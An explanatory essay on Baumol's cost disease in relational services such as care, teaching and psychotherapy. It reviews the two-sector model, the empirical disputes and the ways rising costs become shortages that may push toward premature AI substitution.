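# Cost disease in relational services and the pressure to deploy AI before it is safe

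## What are cost disease and relational services?

Cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in a service's relative cost when its productivity (output per hour of work) stagnates while wages follow productivity growth elsewhere in the economy. A counselling session takes as much of a counsellor's time as it did fifty years ago, but the counsellor's wage has to compete with what factories, banks and software firms now pay. The session therefore becomes more expensive compared with a shirt or a television.

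One argument about AI safety starts from this effect. Its links are:

stagnant productivity → rising relative cost → shortage → demand for AI → weaker safety standards

Care, teaching and counselling take about as many hours of human attention as they did decades ago, so they cost more and more relative to other things. Families and governments then buy less of them than people need, and waiting lists form. Both the people who go without and the people who have to pay turn to AI. Because of that demand, companies and regulators allow AI to be used on weaker evidence than they would otherwise require.

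This causal chain is a hypothesis, and any step in it can fail even if the others hold. A service can become more expensive without causing a shortage, and people facing a shortage may turn to relatives or go without help instead of using a chatbot. The step from stagnant productivity to rising cost is the strongest because it follows arithmetically from a few assumptions. The other steps depend on what voters, buyers, companies and regulators choose to do.

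### From string quartets to a general claim

William Baumol and William Bowen, two Princeton economists, found the effect in the 1960s while studying why theatres and orchestras lose money. In their book *Performing Arts* (1966), they traced the losses to technology. Output per hour in the American economy had grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for half a century, but live performance offered little room for saving labour. Time's report on the study listed common explanations that the two economists had treated as secondary, including incompetent managers, overstaffing by the stage unions and overpaid prima donnas.

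Baumol and Bowen's best-known example is the string quartet. A 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players a total of three hours of labour, and New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes their remark that nobody has yet reduced this much. Elsewhere in the book they compare car workers with musicians playing a Haydn quartet, and Baumol (1995), in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, reprinted the comparison with light edits. The car workers produce 4 per cent more per hour each year and get a 4 per cent pay rise, so the labour cost of a car stays the same. The musicians get the same rise but play no more concerts, so each concert costs 4 per cent more each year. If they settle for a 2 per cent rise, the concert still costs 2 per cent more. Neither general inflation nor greed causes these increases.

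*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) extended the point from concert halls to the whole economy. It divides economic activity into a progressive sector, where output per hour grows quickly, and a stagnant sector, where it grows slowly or not at all. Baumol argues that an activity's sector depends on its technology, not just its growth record, and that the deciding factor is the role of labour. People buying an air conditioner do not know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing those hours. But people judge teaching partly by the hours of labour themselves, so parents worry when a primary class reaches fifty pupils, whatever equipment the school has.

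By 1995 Baumol had given two reasons why productivity stagnates in certain services. Some are hard to standardise, because someone has to work out what is wrong with each patient or car before starting treatment or repairs. In others, quality depends on the amount of personal attention, or people believe that it does. The difference between real and believed dependence matters a good deal once a machine can offer something that resembles attention.

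Cost disease can occur even if productivity in these services rises, as long as it rises more slowly than in other sectors. Baumol acknowledged, for example, that doctors spend a little less time on each visit than they used to, and that jet aeroplanes let professors give more lectures in distant cities.

### The two-sector model

The 1967 model is short enough to give in full. Let L₁ and L₂ be the hours of labour in the stagnant and the progressive sector, and let a and b be constants. Output in the two sectors at time t is

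Y₁ = a·L₁

Y₂ = b·L₂·e^(rt)

so an hour of stagnant work always yields the same amount, while an hour of progressive work yields more each year, at the compound rate r. Both sectors pay the same wage, which keeps pace with productivity in the progressive one:

W = W₀·e^(rt)

Unit cost is the wage bill divided by output. For the stagnant sector that gives

C₁ = W·L₁ / Y₁ = W₀·e^(rt)·L₁ / (a·L₁) = (W₀/a)·e^(rt)

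and for the progressive sector

C₂ = W·L₂ / Y₂ = W₀·e^(rt)·L₂ / (b·L₂·e^(rt)) = W₀/b

In the progressive sector, the growth term appears in both the numerator and denominator of unit cost and cancels, so unit cost stays constant. In the stagnant sector, it appears only in the numerator, so unit cost rises at rate r without limit. The relative cost, C₁/C₂, is (b/a)·e^(rt). The wage cancels out of this ratio, so the result holds even if wages don't rise exactly as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, as long as the two sectors' wages move together. Baumol argued that they do in the long run because workers can change jobs, and a sector whose pay keeps falling further behind will end up with no workers.

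The model also ignores every cost except labour, an assumption Baumol called "patently unrealistic". Including other costs can weaken the cost disease effect, but it can also make the effect occur in more cases. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, a 2026 model of public budgets, labour-intensive public services become relatively more expensive even when automation advances equally in both sectors, because wages rise across the economy and make up a larger share of those services' costs. Data are needed to establish whether real care, teaching and counselling behave like sector one.

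With r at 2 per cent, the relative cost doubles in about 35 years. Suppose a factory worker makes ten lamps an hour today and a counsellor earns the same wage, so an hour of counselling costs as much as ten lamps. After 35 years, the factory worker makes twenty lamps an hour and the hourly wage buys twenty lamps, so an hour of counselling costs as much as twenty lamps, even though the counsellor's work hasn't changed.

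The amount of counselling produced depends on demand. If people keep spending the same share of their money on it, its output shrinks towards nothing relative to the output of lamps. If they insist on keeping the two in proportion, workers must move out of the factories year after year, and overall economic growth slows. Baumol expected the first outcome for fine restaurants and theatres and the second for universities. The model has no shortage in either case, if a shortage means that people cannot get the service at the going price or within the public offer. Everyone willing to pay the higher price gets the service, so the third link of the chain needs another cause.

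### Why a richer society can buy more of both

When the cost of a service doubles, a society can still afford more than half as much of it as before. The lamp economy, with 100 hours of work to divide, shows why.

| | Hours making lamps | Hours counselling | Lamps made | Counselling's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 20 | 800 | 20% |
| In 35 years, nobody changes job | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 20% |
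| In 35 years, ten hours move to counselling | 70 | 30 | 1,400 | 30% |

In the last row, people have 75 per cent more lamps and 50 per cent more counselling than today, for the same hours of work. An hour of counselling still costs an hour of anybody's wages, and has become more expensive only relative to lamps. The share of spending that goes to counselling has to rise, and a person who watches it rise may well feel poorer.

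Baumol ran a similar calculation for the United States in 1995, warning that it was an extrapolation, not a forecast. If relative prices kept rising at their current rate and Americans kept health care and education in step with everything else, health care would rise from 12 per cent of national spending in 1990 to more than 35 per cent in 2040, and education from under 7 per cent to nearly 30. Together they would make up well over half of the economy, yet output of every good and service, including these two, would be more than 3.5 times as large. That multiple looks too high, since the constant 2 per cent overall growth he assumed for simplicity gives about 2.7 over fifty years, but output would still grow. His own 1967 result also implies that growth would slow as labour moved into such services.

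A decade later, Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the “New Economy”*, called it "a sort of money illusion" to think that a growing economy must cut back on the arts, health care or education. The productivity growth that makes these services relatively expensive also makes it possible to pay for them. This is true of a society's total resources, but each household's income may not keep pace, and voters may not agree to the taxes.

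### Two reasons why a service resists automation

Relational services, such as care, teaching and counselling, are those in which a person's attention, judgement or presence is part of what the recipient values. They are a narrower group than Baumol's stagnant sector, which also includes street cleaning and car repair. The word "relational" comes from *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. He uses "relational sector" for the part of the economy in which the human element is part of the product's value. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, guides and much of hospitality. He expects spending and jobs to shift towards this sector as AI makes other things cheap.

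In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas used the example of a doctor to explain how to tell whether a job is relational. Software could fill in the insurance forms and call the drug companies, and eventually do everything except deliver the diagnosis and offer support. The job is relational if patients will pay more to have a human do that last part. Imas said economists lack the data to apply this test across occupations. The experiments in his essay concern art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and of an AI-made one by 21 per cent. This is some evidence that people care who made a thing, but it is weak evidence about nursing homes, where residents presumably want a nurse for reasons other than exclusivity.

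Allison Pugh, a sociologist at the University of Virginia, studied the subject from the workers' perspective. For her book *The Last Human Job* she spent five years interviewing and observing people such as chaplains, teachers, therapists and hairdressers, and she calls the work they have in common "connective labour". In UVA Today's *Q&A* she defined it as the work of seeing another person, and having that person feel seen, as part of creating value. People rarely pay for this work directly, but teachers and nurses use it to achieve the results people do pay for, such as a pupil learning algebra or a patient getting diabetes under control.

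The two accounts overlap, but they imply different obstacles for AI. If connection is a means to learning algebra, the obstacle is technical, and a machine that taught algebra equally well in another way would overcome it. If the pupil or the parents want a human teacher as such, better software does not remove the obstacle. Imas likewise distinguishes sectors that are hard to automate because of technical limits from sectors whose value depends on their not being automated. Pugh would put a good deal of connective labour in the second group. She holds that it also gives people dignity and self-knowledge. Evans (2026), in *Book reviews*, reports that in the introduction to the book's 2026 edition she asks whether people need to be seen by another human being in particular.

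Survey evidence suggests that both obstacles are real. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations to separate objections to AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reprints their abstract. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30 per cent of occupations given AI's abilities at the time. The figure rose to 58 per cent when they were asked to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a human. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance, but more of it remained even when respondents assumed that AI performed well. Teaching young children seems to attract objections of principle. *Why (not)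 use AI?* (2025), which studied how people justify their views on particular AI uses, found that reasoning from rules such as "human interaction is better" was most common for an AI primary school teacher, at 30 per cent. These are survey opinions, and a parent who objects to an AI teacher on principle may still use one when the school has no maths teacher.

AI's effect on cost disease depends on why a service still needs human labour. If the obstacle is technical and AI overcomes it, output per hour jumps and the service leaves the stagnant sector. If people value having a human do the work, the AI version is a different and cheaper product, and the human version stays stagnant. Its relative cost may also rise faster, because AI raises productivity growth (r) in the rest of the economy. At 4 per cent growth elsewhere, the relative cost of a human hour doubles in about 17 years, compared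 with 35 years at 2 per cent.

Most jobs contain both kinds of work. A care worker writes up notes, a task hardly anyone would miss, and also sits with a frightened person at night.

### Substitution and augmentation

Substitution means using AI in place of the human who would deliver a service, as when a chatbot conducts a counselling session. Augmentation means using AI to help a human who still delivers the service, as when software writes the counsellor's notes afterwards. People judge the two very differently. In the Harvard survey, 94 to 96 per cent of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business.

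Because approval is so lopsided, sellers have a reason to prefer the word "augmentation". The HBS AI Institute, summarising the study for business readers, recommends keeping human contact in morally sensitive tasks and "carefully framing AI as augmentation rather than replacement". That framing may not match practice, so the test is whether a human still delivers the service to the person receiving it.

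Augmentation lowers the cost of a relational service once, but doesn't stop it from rising. Suppose each session takes a counsellor two hours, one with the client and one on paperwork, and AI takes over all the paperwork. The cost per session halves. The remaining hour still gets no more productive, so if productivity elsewhere grows 2 per cent a year, the relative cost is back where it started after 35 years. Baumol noticed something similar in television, where the technical side of broadcasting became so cheap that live performance came to dominate budgets, and total costs kept rising about as fast as those of the theatre. Substitution removes the counsellor's remaining hour as well, which makes it more tempting than augmentation for anyone trying to hold down a budget.

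### What "before it is safe" means

An AI system is deployed before it is safe if people rely on it before evidence shows that its harms are rare enough, and known well enough, for that use. By this standard, even a system that turns out to be harmless was deployed too early if people relied on it before anyone could know that. A safe system may still cause some harm, since human counsellors and teachers can't promise to be harmless either.

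The words "for that use" matter because good evidence that a program helps twelve-year-olds with fractions doesn't show a school how the same program will answer a twelve-year-old who mentions wanting to die. A single mistake in relational work can also do great harm. *Only Connect*, a Hedgehog Review essay on Pugh's book, puts this strongly: "the smallest word or gesture can transform or destroy a life."

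Rare harms of that kind are hard to rule out. If 3,000 people try a counselling system and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the usual 95 per cent upper bound is three divided by the number of people observed). At that rate, a million users would suffer about a thousand serious injuries or deaths. A trial that reports only average benefit is even less useful to a regulator, because most users can improve while a few get much worse.

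## Do care, teaching and counselling have cost disease?

The two-sector model assumes that productivity in services grows more slowly than in the rest of the economy, but that pay keeps up. Whether these assumptions are true of real services, and how much of the growth in spending they explain, are empirical questions.

Between 1990 and 2020, American prices for health care, education and childcare all rose faster than prices for consumer goods and services in general, according to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in the journal Intereconomics. Cost disease could explain this pattern, but so could hospitals without competitors or schools that keep hiring administrators. A good test needs evidence that would be absent without cost disease.

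### Prices across whole economies

The broadest test compares industries. The theory predicts that prices rise faster in industries where productivity grows more slowly. If workers and owners in fast-improving industries instead kept the gains as higher pay and profits, an industry's productivity growth would not affect its prices. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) found that in the United States from 1948 to 2001, when an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly than another's, its prices rose about one point a year faster.

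Nordhaus's data supported Baumol's other predictions less well. Output grew more slowly in stagnant industries than in progressive ones, rather than staying in proportion as Baumol had predicted. When an industry's productivity growth was one percentage point higher, its output growth was about three-quarters of a point higher. Even so, Nordhaus estimated that the changing mix of industries reduced overall productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year.

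Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*, ran similar tests on sixteen European countries from 1995 onwards. Prices again rose faster where productivity grew more slowly, but the relation was much weaker. Labour productivity growth one percentage point lower went with price growth 0.18 points higher across the whole sample, and 0.41 points higher in a group of six richer countries that includes France and Germany. Their use of annual figures may explain some of the difference from Nordhaus's result, since productivity fluctuates with the business cycle while prices adjust slowly. They found no drag on overall growth, because the more productive industries also expanded faster.

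Cost disease is a tendency across industries, stronger in the American data than in the European data. Care, teaching and counselling make up a small part of both datasets, and their output is among the hardest to measure.

### The dispute over health spending

Health care has had the most attention. Official figures for its prices and productivity are unreliable, so in 2008 the economist Jochen Hartwig proposed a test that needs neither:

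growth in health spending = α + β·(wage growth − productivity growth) + other causes

Wages and productivity here are those of the whole economy. When pay rises faster than output per worker, most industries can absorb part of the difference through their own productivity gains. A stagnant service cannot, so it has to pass the difference on to whoever pays the bill. β should therefore be above zero if the theory of cost disease is true, and about zero if it is false. Hartwig found a clearly positive β in 19 OECD countries, and many economists have since reused his method.

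*Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* (Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist, 2024), one of the newest applications, uses data from 23 countries between 1971 and 2019. Using a method that gives less weight to outliers, it estimates β at between 0.72 and 0.80 for total health spending. β stayed positive and statistically significant in every one of thousands of regressions that varied the list of other causes, which included ageing, unemployment and sugar consumption. The paper describes these results as correlations and does not claim to have identified a cause.

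A more basic problem is that Hartwig's variable, once adjusted for inflation, equals the yearly change in labour's share of national income, which averages 0.0 per cent in this sample. The variable therefore explains none of the long-run rise in health spending, however large β is. In Baumol's labour-only model, labour's share is always 100 per cent, so the variable would stay at zero even as the relative cost of the stagnant service kept rising. The regressions do show that health spending rises faster in years when pay grows faster than output, which is consistent with cost disease but leaves fifty years of growth mostly unexplained.

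Atanda and Reed (2020), in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, reproduced Hartwig's numbers but argued that he had tested the wrong hypothesis. Using the hypothesis they consider correct, they found that his data "strongly reject" cost disease as the explanation. Hartwig published *A Reply to Atanda and Reed* the same year, and the two sides still disagree. The 2024 paper he co-wrote describes the effect as thoroughly confirmed by the literature and does not cite Atanda and Reed.

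It also leaves out Atanda, Menclova and Reed (2018), who in *Is health care infected by Baumol's cost disease?* built a two-sector model from Baumol's assumptions. The model predicts that as productivity in the whole economy rises, health care's share of jobs and its relative price should both rise. They tested these predictions on data from 28 OECD countries (1995 to 2016) and 14 American industry groups (1947 to 2015). Any two series that grow over time will appear related, even if neither affects the other, and after correcting for this and other problems they found little support for the theory. Their result deserves some discounting too, because cost disease is itself a slow trend and a method that removes shared trends is less able to detect it.

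Pomp (2008), in *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect*, tested for cost disease more directly by comparing health spending with productivity. In a panel of OECD countries, 1 per cent higher productivity across the economy was associated with about 0.5 per cent higher real health spending. But higher productivity also makes people richer, and richer people buy more health care, so the same association could appear without cost disease.

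### Rival explanations

Total spending is therefore a poor guide to cost disease. It can grow because each hour of a service costs more, because people buy more hours, or because money goes to something other than the service. The main explanations imply different patterns in more detailed data.

| Explanation | What should rise if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cost disease | Pay per hour in the service, in step with pay elsewhere |
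| Demand that grows with income | Staff hours for each person served |
| Administrative growth | The share of spending on staff who do not teach, treat or care for anyone |
| Licensing limits | Pay in the licensed occupation, faster than pay for comparable workers |
| Market power | Prices, faster than the provider's own costs |

Cost disease also differs from licensing, market power and administration in that it can keep raising prices without any new event. A forty-year-old licence rule can explain why a service is expensive, but not why its price is still rising, unless the rule has become stricter or demand keeps growing while supply is fixed.

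Rising income is the most serious rival explanation for the growth of services. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021) estimated a model in which relative prices and rising incomes move economic activity between farming, manufacturing and services. They used household surveys from the United States and India and postwar data from 39 countries, and attributed over three quarters of the shift to income. On this estimate, services grew mostly because people want more of them as they become richer. This is consistent with Nordhaus, because the model takes changes in relative prices as given and estimates only how much they alter what people buy. The relative price of an hour of nursing can rise as Baumol said, and that rise can still explain only a small part of the growth in nursing.

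In Switzerland, real health spending per person has more than quintupled since 1960, while income per person has roughly doubled. Lerch, Colombier and Brändle (2025), in *Determinants of Healthcare Expenditure*, attribute about half of the growth in spending to income and about 15 per cent to ageing. They find that cost disease also contributed from the mid-1970s. The share attributed to income includes much of the effect of new medical technology, which they could not separate out.

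*Disease or Utopia?* (Chen and Moul, 2014) separates cost disease from the income effect in American education by looking at numbers of teachers instead of spending. Higher productivity in manufacturing makes teachers relatively more expensive, which would lead schools to hire fewer per pupil, but it also makes families richer, which would lead schools to hire more. The paper found that higher manufacturing productivity lowered the ratio of teachers to pupils. This favours cost disease, at least as one of the forces acting on schools.

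Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok considered several of these rival explanations in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), a study of American education and health care. They concluded that prices rose mainly because skilled labour, such as teachers, faculty, doctors and nurses, became more expensive. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, a critical review, quotes them calling this "the best, albeit perhaps pedestrian, explanation". They gave little weight to administrative growth because instruction's share of school spending had stayed fairly steady. If administrators had been the main cause, that share would have fallen sharply.

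Their account depends on pay in these occupations having risen, and Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) objects to this reliance on wages. The objection has force for schoolteachers. Their average salary in US public schools was no higher after inflation in the early 2020s than in 1990, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The two-sector model assumes that salaries keep up with productivity elsewhere, and teachers' salaries did not, although the cost of their pensions and health insurance rose. Doctors' pay is high, but training places limit their numbers, so it is hard to separate cost disease from the effects of licensing.

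The evidence on market power comes mainly from health care. In one macroeconomic model of the American health sector, growing concentration among providers raises relative prices more than any other factor, though cost disease is also important. That finding probably applies less well to childminders and self-employed therapists, who have many competitors. Licensing requirements also vary widely. American federal rules require 75 hours of training for a nursing home aide, while a psychologist usually needs a doctorate.

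### What counts as an hour's output

All these tests depend on what statisticians count as output. Governments provide most schooling and much care free, so these services have no market price, and national accounts have traditionally valued their output at what it costs to provide them. Measured productivity then cannot grow, even if teaching improves. Some countries now count pupils or treatments instead. This helps, but a school that cuts its classes from thirty pupils to twenty then appears a third less productive. Kaivo-oja, Kinder and Stenvall (2025) go further and reject as flawed any assessment of public services through cost disease.

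Ignoring improvements in quality causes a related error. If this year's treatment costs 3 per cent more than last year's and works 3 per cent better, a buyer who cares about results pays the same for them as before. A price index that misses the improvement records 3 per cent inflation. *Baumol's disease and health care inflation*, a University of Alabama dissertation, estimated that official figures overstated American health inflation by up to 1 per cent a year. An overstatement of 1 per cent a year for 35 years would exaggerate the final price by about 40 per cent. After the correction, health prices still rose much faster than other prices, but only for some groups of people.

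The same error can also create false evidence for cost disease. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that rises one point too fast makes productivity growth look one point too slow. An industry with badly measured quality will show high inflation and low productivity growth together, in the same one-for-one relation that Nordhaus found. He covered many industries whose output is easier to count, so this error is unlikely to explain his whole result, but it is a good reason not to treat his coefficient as a measurement of cost disease in teaching or nursing.

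Productivity in relational services can also be overstated, because part of what people want is the time itself. A home care agency that cuts its visits from thirty minutes to fifteen doubles the number of visits per hour. This doubles productivity if the old person needed only a pill and a meal. But if the visit was also their only conversation of the day, the agency has halved what each visit provides, and productivity has not risen.

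Psychotherapy can look stagnant or progressive depending on how its output is measured. A therapist will always produce about one session an hour, so cost disease applies almost by definition if output is measured in sessions. But if output is the number of people who recover, a new method that needs eight sessions instead of sixteen doubles productivity, even with sessions of the same length. Whether cost disease applies by this measure depends on the pace of clinical progress.

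### Long-term care

The spending studies provide more evidence of cost disease in long-term care than in any other service here, but that evidence is weaker than it seems. Celebi and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.92 for long-term care and 0.69 for the rest of health care, and reported the difference as highly significant. However, they treated more than a thousand overlapping regressions on the same data as independent observations, which makes almost any gap look highly significant. When they compared the two effects directly in their simpler models, they found little evidence of a difference. In Switzerland, Lerch and colleagues found that cost disease particularly affected public health spending, and suggested long-term care as the likely reason.

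Neither result uses data on care workers' pay or the hours of care each resident gets, which would test the mechanism directly. Pay may well be the weak point in that mechanism. A care home competes for staff with shops and warehouses much more than with software firms, and American home health and personal care aides earned a median of $16.78 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The relative cost of care therefore depends on wages near the bottom of the labour market. Where those wages lag behind average productivity, care's relative cost rises more slowly than the model suggests.

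### Childcare

Childcare is closer to the string quartet than any other service, because the law often fixes the number of staff. English nurseries need one adult for every three children under two, so each baby's place costs at least a third of a carer's pay, before rent and food. If carers' pay keeps up with parents' pay, that third takes the same share of a parent's earnings every year, while clothes and televisions take a shrinking share. American prices from 1990 to 2020 fit this pattern.

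A full test would also have to show that carers' pay kept up, which the price series alone can't do. The median American childcare worker earned $15.41 an hour in 2024, but a single year's figure doesn't show how pay has changed. Stricter staffing rules would also raise prices, by adding hours per child. Growth in total childcare spending is especially weak evidence, because measured spending rises when parents replace a grandmother with a nursery, even though the amount of care has not changed.

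### Schooling

The data on teaching are better, but they fit the cost disease explanation less well. American public schools had about 22 pupils per teacher in 1970 and about 16 in the late 2010s, or nearly 40 per cent more teachers for the same number of pupils. Much of the growth in spending per pupil therefore went on extra staff. Chen and Moul's result suggests that cost disease limited hiring, but other forces, such as demand from richer parents and new duties towards disabled pupils, increased it by more.

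Most estimates of the size of cost disease are modest. Manabu Nose of the International Monetary Fund (2015) studied public spending per pupil across countries and found that cost disease contributed much less than the theory implies. He gave more weight to teachers' pay premiums over market wages. Robert Martin and Carter Hill (2014) attributed between 23 and 32 per cent of rising costs at American universities to cost disease. Teaching is technologically a stagnant service, but since 1990 American school districts have avoided part of the predicted cost by letting teachers' salaries fall behind.

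### Psychotherapy

Psychotherapy appears to fit the cost disease model best, though it has the least evidence. The fifty-minute session has hardly changed, and a therapist with a graduate degree could do other well-paid work, so both of the model's assumptions look plausible. But none of the tests above measures psychotherapy separately. Celebi and colleagues define acute care as everything except long-term care, so their acute care total includes both therapy and heart surgery.

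Prices are hard to interpret too. Insurers and public health services set many of the fees, so if an insurer freezes a fee for ten years, costs can rise without any visible effect until therapists stop accepting it. The therapist's time per patient is also less fixed than it looks. A ninety-minute group of eight takes about eleven minutes of the therapist's time per person, and if some of them recover as well as they would have alone, productivity for those patients has risen more than fourfold without any new technology.

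To settle the question, researchers would need several decades of data on fees actually paid, therapists' earnings and therapist hours per recovery. England's public talking therapy service already publishes recovery rates and the average number of sessions, so researchers can do part of that calculation there.

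## Why do rising costs turn into shortages?

Baumol's model predicts higher prices, not queues. When prices rise, some clients give up counselling because they can't afford it, even though they may need help badly. In a shortage, people who could pay or who are entitled to free care also go without.

High prices and shortages often occur together. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online therapy company's reduced rate. Others had faced waiting lists of several months, which, unlike the prices, are evidence of a shortage.

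A queue forms only when something stops the price from rising or stops workers from responding to a higher price. The main candidates are public budgets, fixed fees, limits on entry to a profession, and employers with enough power to hold wages down.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than wages

When a government provides a service free, price cannot ration it. The number of hours available is the budget divided by the cost of an hour, so it falls whenever wages grow faster than the budget. Suppose that a service's budget grows 1 per cent a year in real terms, wages grow 2 per cent, and need grows 1 per cent because the population is ageing. With everything set at 100 today, the result is:

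| | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 100 | 110 | 122 |
| Hourly wage | 100 | 122 | 149 |
| Hours the budget buys | 100 | 91 | 82 |
| Need | 100 | 110 | 122 |
| Hours per unit of need | 100 | 82 | 67 |

Hours fall by about 18 per cent in 20 years, since (1.01/1.02)²⁰ is about 0.82, and hours per unit of need fall by about a third. The budget still grows every year, so a minister could truthfully announce record spending each year.

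Managers can respond to the missing hours by shortening visits or refusing people with milder problems, instead of letting the waiting list grow. Refusing more people can even shorten the list without helping anyone. If managers change neither visit length nor eligibility, the list grows every year. A service that accepts 1,000 people a year and treats 900 adds 100 to its list annually, until enough of them give up, pay privately or find something else.

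England's health service has a similar funding rule, the Mental Health Investment Standard, which sets a minimum for what local health boards spend on mental health. From 2026/27 to 2028/29 that minimum is based on no real growth, according to NHS England's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27*. If wages rose 2 per cent a year in real terms, flat funding would buy about 6 per cent fewer hours after three years. But boards may spend more than the minimum, and NHS pay may rise more slowly than that.

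There is some evidence that keeping to a budget limits the quantity of services provided. Max Warner's analysis for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?*, found that in 2025-26 the NHS broadly kept to its planned budget for the first time in over a decade, partly because hospital activity grew more slowly.

Children's mental health care in England fits the example less well. The number of under-18s with at least one NHS contact in a year rose by 71 per cent, from a baseline of 513,964 to 879,955 in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Mental Health Dashboard*. The queue also grew. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reports that 396,447 children were waiting for a first contact in early 2026, up from 333,307 a year earlier, and that their median wait had lengthened from 288 to 301 days. The dashboard counts each child once, however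 often they were seen, so hours per child may have fallen. But far more children got some help, which suggests that rising demand did more than falling supply to lengthen this queue.

### Fees below what workers can earn elsewhere

Insurers and public programmes often leave a service to private practitioners but fix the fee. Suppose an insurer pays $100 a session, the same as a therapist could earn from other clients or other work. If the insurer freezes the fee for ten years while those other earnings rise 2 per cent a year, the therapist could earn $122 elsewhere. Therapists then fill their hours first with clients who can pay $122 themselves, and clients who rely on insurance wait for the hours that are left.

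Cost disease contributes directly to this process because it keeps raising the earnings that the fee has to match. Many American therapists avoid insurance. In 2016 only 43 per cent of psychiatrists, and 19 per cent of mental health providers who are not physicians, belonged to any insurance network in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. HRSA's *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), a report by the federal agency that tracks health staffing, compiles these figures and lists low fees and paperwork as the main reasons providers give. In many states insurers pay primary care doctors more than psychiatrists for the same mental health service.

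These figures are about ten years old. They show that low fees keep therapists out of insurance networks, but they do not show that cost disease made the fees low, since insurers may have paid badly from the start. Fixed fees also do not explain every full practice. HRSA reports that six in ten American psychologists take no new patients, although those who work for themselves could raise their fees until demand fell to match their hours. Some may keep their fees down out of loyalty to existing clients, or because they think charging more would be wrong.

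### Limits on training places and licences

Entry limits on their own also lead to higher prices rather than queues. If a town has 100 therapists and no more can qualify, fees rise until enough clients give up. The limits matter for shortages because they block the usual remedy, which is to offer better pay. If a government raises pay to shorten a queue but no new therapists can qualify, the extra money mostly goes to existing therapists. Training time has the same effect for a while, since someone who decides today to become a psychologist will not see clients independently for years.

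American medicine is the best-documented case. *Cost Disease Socialism*, a paper from the Niskanen Center think tank (Teles, Hammond and Takash, 2021), describes how federal reports from 1980 onwards warned of a surplus of doctors. Medical schools then added no new places for decades. The surplus never came, and the United States now has fewer practising physicians per person than almost any other developed country. Two-thirds of new doctors also choose specialist careers, which leaves primary care especially short.

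Licensing also limits where people can work. American states have different rules about what each kind of therapist may do, which makes it harder for a counsellor with free hours in one state to see clients in another, even by video.

### Employers that can hold wages down

An employer with few competitors for staff, which economists call a monopsony, can leave posts empty and still profit. For example, a nursing home might have ten aides earning $17 an hour. An eleventh would come for $18, but the home would then have to give the other ten the same rise, so hiring her would add $28 an hour to its wage bill. If an extra aide brings in $24 an hour, the home won't raise its pay. It would still hire someone at $17, so it advertises the job at that wage and the job stays vacant.

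The evidence for this power in care work is mixed. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Douglas Staiger, Joanne Spetz and Ciaran Phibbs, 2010) studied a change in how American veterans' hospitals set nurses' pay. It found that the number of nurses willing to work at a hospital hardly responded to its wages, so hospitals could underpay without losing many staff. *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?* (Jordan Matsudaira, 2014) found the opposite for nursing home aides. When California required homes to employ more aides, they did not have to raise wages to hire them.

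Monopsony would produce vacancies even without cost disease. It also counteracts cost disease by stopping pay in the stagnant service from keeping up with pay elsewhere.

### What official shortage figures count

Some shortage figures measure unmet need, meaning people who would benefit from a service but don't get it. Others measure unfilled posts, meaning jobs that an employer has the money for but can't fill. If a council saves money by abolishing ten vacant counselling posts, the number of unfilled posts falls by ten but unmet need stays the same.

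UNESCO's *Global report on teachers* provides official figures for teachers. For long-term care, Japan's health ministry and Germany's Federal Statistical Office published projections in 2024, and Skills for Care, the workforce body for adult social care in England, counts vacancies.

| Figure | What it counts | Sense of "shortage" |
|---|---|---|
| United States: 137 million people, December 2025 (HRSA) | People covered by a mental health shortage designation | Unmet need |
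| United States: 99,840 psychologists, 2038 (HRSA) | Projected demand minus projected supply, in full-time posts | Projected unmet demand |
| England: 1,415,045 people, July 2026 (NHS England) | People waiting for assessment, treatment or support | Unmet need |
| World: 44 million teachers by 2030 (UNESCO) | Recruits needed for universal primary and secondary schooling | Unmet need, plus replacement of leavers |
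| Japan: 570,000 care workers by 2040 (health ministry) | Extra workers needed compared with 2022 | Projected need |
| Germany: 280,000 to 690,000 nursing and care staff by 2049 (Federal Statistical Office) | Projected need minus projected supply, including hospitals | Projected unmet need |
| England: 111,000 care posts, 2024/25 (Skills for Care) | Vacancies in adult social care | Unfilled posts |

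The American count of 137 million people, about 40 per cent of the population, depends on a rough threshold. An area generally qualifies as short if it has at least 30,000 people per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), so a town with no psychiatrist but plenty of counsellors can qualify. The threshold is also low. About 6,800 more practitioners would remove every designation in the country, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, but the projected gap for 2038 is nearly 100,000 psychologists and about as many mental health counsellors.

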